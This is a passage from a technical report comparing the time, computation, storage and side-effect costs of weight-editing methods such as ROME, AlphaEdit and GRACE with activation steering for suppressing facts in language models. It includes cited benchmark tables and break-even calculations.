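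These minutes don't include tuning. Turani and colleagues chose the layer and strength by running a full evaluation for each of ten strengths at every candidate layer. They did this once per model, so tuning time doesn't grow with the number of facts.

A quick search may be enough to tune steering. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested steering as a way to improve models' answers to reasoning and mathematics questions. It estimates that tuning on 100 examples takes about five minutes per task on an H100 GPU. On Llama-2-7B, this quick search raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 61.0%, compared with 61.3% for the full search. Suppressing a fact without side effects may need more careful tuning than improving accuracy.

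In the same study, Feng and colleagues needed 14 minutes and 41 seconds to process 6,700 pairs of contrasting texts with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and pick out the activations to steer, or about 0.13 seconds per pair. At that rate, making a vector for a single fact from 20 pairs would take less than 3 seconds. Processing the 100 or so pairs that SAKE uses would take 13 seconds, about as long as a ROME edit, but SAKE also has to calculate its matrix, and someone has to write the sentences.

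### ROME and an activation method in the same study

Times from different studies are hard to compare because the models and GPUs differ. He et al. and Lin et al. each timed ROME alongside GRACE, which changes activations instead of weights. GRACE keeps a list of stored hidden states. When the current state at a chosen layer is close enough to one of them, GRACE replaces the layer's output with a vector saved for that fact. GRACE is closer to patching from a stored donor than to adding a steering vector, but it also combines a gate with a change to the activations.

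GRACE took 4.3 seconds to add a fact to Llama-2-7B, about a third of ROME's time. In the tests on code models, GRACE was among the methods that took 2.0 to 5.2 seconds, while ROME took 7.6. GRACE still has to search for its replacement vector step by step, whereas a steering vector only requires computing averages. Neither study timed GUARD-IT, SAKE or a plain steering vector, so steering's speed advantage over ROME on the same hardware remains an estimate.

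### What happens to the speed of each query?

Ren, Song and colleagues (ICML 2026) made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They measured how long an edited model takes to generate 50 tokens, compared with the original. Weight edits added no delay, because the edited matrix is the same size as the old one. Methods that keep new facts outside the weights were generally slower, and no method was fast both at adding facts and at answering queries.

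That result applies less directly to steering, because SCR, the main external method in the comparison, does extra work that steering doesn't require. SCR stores facts as text. For every question, it searches this store, asks the model which fact is relevant and adds that fact to the prompt, so the model also has a longer prompt to read before it answers. Prompt-based methods also vary widely in speed. In tests by Fu and colleagues, IKE took 1.71 seconds to answer and a method that makes the model reason about each edit took 4.07, compared with 1.55 for ROME.

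GRACE is a better guide to the speed of steering. In He and colleagues' benchmark, GRACE took 1.650 seconds per query, compared with 1.644 for ROME and 1.657 for MEMIT. But the times for weight editors ranged from 1.56 to 1.78 seconds, even though editing doesn't change how much computation the model does per token, so the benchmark can't detect a delay of a few per cent.

### How much arithmetic does steering add?

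A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Its hidden states typically hold 4,096 numbers, and adding a scaled vector takes one multiplication and one addition for each of them:

$$\frac{2 \times 4{,}096}{16 \times 10^9} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

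This is half a millionth of the work the model already does. The same calculation for other interventions gives:

| Intervention on an 8B model | Extra operations | Share of the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector at one layer | 8,192 per token | Half a millionth |
| Project out a direction at one layer | 16,384 per token | One millionth |
| Apply a 4,096 × 4,096 map, as SAKE does | 34 million per token | 0.2% |
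| Run a new donor prompt for patching | One pass over the donor prompt | About the same as reading the question |

GUARD-IT also measures the state's length and restores it, which brings its total added computation to about two millionths of the model's own. MEGA steers 19 layers of Llama-2-7B. Full-size maps at those layers would add 4% to 5%, but MEGA adds less because it compresses the states.

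The gate takes more computation than the vector. GUARD-IT's sentence encoder has 22 million parameters, so it performs up to 44 million operations per token, or about 0.3% of what the 8B model does. The encoder runs only on the question, so for a question of 30 tokens and an answer of 100, it adds about 0.06% to the total computation. This supports Turani and colleagues' description of the step as lightweight.

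A donor run takes much more computation. With the same question and answer lengths, a 30-token donor prompt adds 23%. Saving the donor's states in advance avoids this extra work, but only for predictable questions.

### Measured delays are larger

Operation counts exclude the time a program spends starting each calculation and moving data. Feng and colleagues measured the actual delay for three steering methods on the Gemma model, with one input processed at a time on an H100. ITI adds vectors to selected attention heads. SADI adjusts selected components by an amount that depends on the input. Their own method, AUSteer, rescales at most 100 individual numbers.

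| Method | Time for 7,091 inputs | Seconds per input | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53 min 12 s | 0.45 | – |
| AUSteer | 54 min 41 s | 0.46 | 2.8% |
| SADI | 55 min 5 s | 0.47 | 3.5% |
| ITI | 59 min 29 s | 0.50 | 11.8% |

Rescaling 100 numbers requires almost no arithmetic, so nearly all of AUSteer's delay must have another cause. It probably comes from the code that interrupts the model at each steered layer, and better software could reduce it. Some of the delay may also be noise, since repeated runs varied by about the same amount, 0.005 to 0.01 seconds per input. ITI's delay of 0.05 seconds is too large for that variation to explain. None of the methods noticeably increased memory use, which stayed at 18 GB.

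These methods have no gate and don't suppress facts, so the figures measure only the overhead of intervening in a running model. If a vector is always on, a developer can fold it into a bias and avoid the delay completely.

### Serving many users at once

A company with many customers usually processes their requests in batches, so the requests in a batch share any fixed delay that steering adds at a layer. But some requests may need one vector, some another and most none, so the server has to apply the right change to each. Serving software also runs faster when it compiles the model's calculations into a fixed sequence. Steering code that interrupts this sequence can lose some of that speed, and a test with one input at a time would not reveal the slowdown.

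Steering can also interfere with caching. A server often saves attention's intermediate results for text that many prompts share, such as a company's standing instructions. If steering changes the hidden states for that text, the later layers produce different results, and steered requests can't use the saved ones. A developer can avoid this by steering only the tokens that come after the shared text.

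### When does an edit pay for itself?

An edit takes longer to make, while steering adds a little to every query. If $E$ is the time for the edit, $S$ the time to prepare the steering vector and $\delta$ the delay per query, the two methods have used the same amount of time after

$$N = \frac{E - S}{\delta}$$

queries. Take 12 seconds for a ROME edit, 2.6 seconds for a vector made from 20 pairs, and AUSteer's delay of 0.0125 seconds. Then $N = 9.4 / 0.0125$, or about 750 queries. With ITI's longer delay, the edit pays for itself after about 180. With the slower ROME time from Fu and colleagues and AUSteer's delay, it takes about 1,500.

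A gate changes the break-even point, because most queries then run only the gate. If the gate takes 2 milliseconds per query and one query in 1,000 triggers steering, the break-even point rises to about 4,700 queries.

The break-even point rises much further when there are many facts, because one gate can check a question against all of them. If editing 200 facts with ROME takes 40 minutes and preparing to steer takes 10.6 minutes, GUARD-IT's longest preparation time, then with the same gate, steering takes more total time than editing only after nearly 900,000 queries. A popular chatbot could answer that many in a day, but an internal company tool with 500 queries a day would need almost five years.

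These results are rough, since they combine times from different models and GPUs and assume that both methods suppress the facts equally well. The costs are also small. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a 12-second edit costs one cent. For most developers, computing time is therefore a weak reason to choose one method over the other, and the effect on the rest of the model matters more.

### Storing and undoing changes

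At two bytes per number, a steering vector for an 8B model takes up 8 KB and a SAKE map takes up 34 MB. For 1,000 facts, the vectors need 8 MB and the maps need 34 GB, about twice as much as the model itself. A ROME edit needs no extra storage to run because it replaces existing weights. To subtract the edit later, a developer has to keep two vectors, which together take up about 37 KB for Llama 3 8B.

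A single change is easiest to undo with SAKE, because the developer just deletes one map and its gate. Turani and colleagues note that a developer using GUARD-IT can inspect, update or roll back each request. But requests can share a cluster, so removing one cleanly means rebuilding the clusters from the remaining requests, which takes minutes.

Removing one of 100 ROME edits is harder because the later edits depend on it. The clean way to do this is to reload the original weights and repeat the other 99 edits, which takes about 20 minutes at 12 seconds each.

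### What repeated edits do to the model

Those 99 edits may also leave the model useless. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) edited a version of Llama 8B trained to reason step by step, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. None of the edits involved mathematics. Besides ROME and AlphaEdit, they tested RECT, which limits how much ROME changes the weights, and MEND, which trains a separate network to predict the right change.

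| Average score in mathematics (%) | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 53.5 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |

ROME did little harm at first, so a developer who tested the model after ten edits would have had no warning. The edits themselves also failed. The model gave the new answer to 36% of the original questions when ROME made one edit at a time, but to 1% after a full sequence of 100 edits.

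Ren and colleagues, most of whom also worked on this benchmark, offer a geometric explanation. A model's hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Let $s_k$ be the typical size of the variation along direction $k$, and $c_k$ the amount by which an edit shifts the states in that direction. The relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

If an edit shifts the states by 0.01, the change is 0.1% of the normal variation in a direction where the states normally vary by 10, but ten times the normal variation in a direction where they vary by 0.001. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the variation in the largest direction was over 100 million times that in the smallest, so small edits can cause large relative changes. If $T$ edits all push the same way, the change is $T$ times as large.

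A large relative change does harm only if later layers use that direction, so Ren and colleagues compared $R_k$ with performance as edits accumulated. For ROME, larger changes went with fewer successful edits (rank correlation −0.86) and more damage to other knowledge (−0.91). For AlphaEdit, neither correlation was significant. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because each additional ROME edit moves the weights further and does more damage. The two would rise together even if the weak directions had no role.

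AlphaEdit avoids most of the harm to mathematics, but it needs moderately more time and memory than ROME. It took a third longer per edit in the tests on Llama-2-7B, and on the code models it used 17.2 GB of memory, compared with about 11.8 GB for ROME. After every edit in a large set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 69% of them and to 56% of reworded versions. But its accuracy on other facts about the same subjects fell from 14.3% to 8.4%, a loss of about two-fifths of its correct answers.

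Weight editing becomes less effective as the number of edits grows. Fu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change the sentiment that models express about a topic. On Llama 3 8B, its success rate fell from 76% after 1,000 edits to 53% after 10,000. On a 10-billion-parameter Falcon model, it fell only from 78% to 71%.

Steering avoids this kind of damage because each change starts from the original weights. GUARD-IT's overall score held steady through ten successive requests. But steering can also disturb more unrelated questions as the number of facts grows. If every fact has its own gate, and each gate wrongly fires on 0.01% of unrelated questions, then 1,000 independent gates will disturb about 10% of them.

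A stricter gate reduces these false alarms but misses more rewordings. GRACE is an extreme case. After all the edits to Llama-2-7B, the model gave the new answer to 93% of the original questions, and its answers to unrelated questions were intact. When He and colleagues reworded the edited questions, the model gave the new answer to only 3%.
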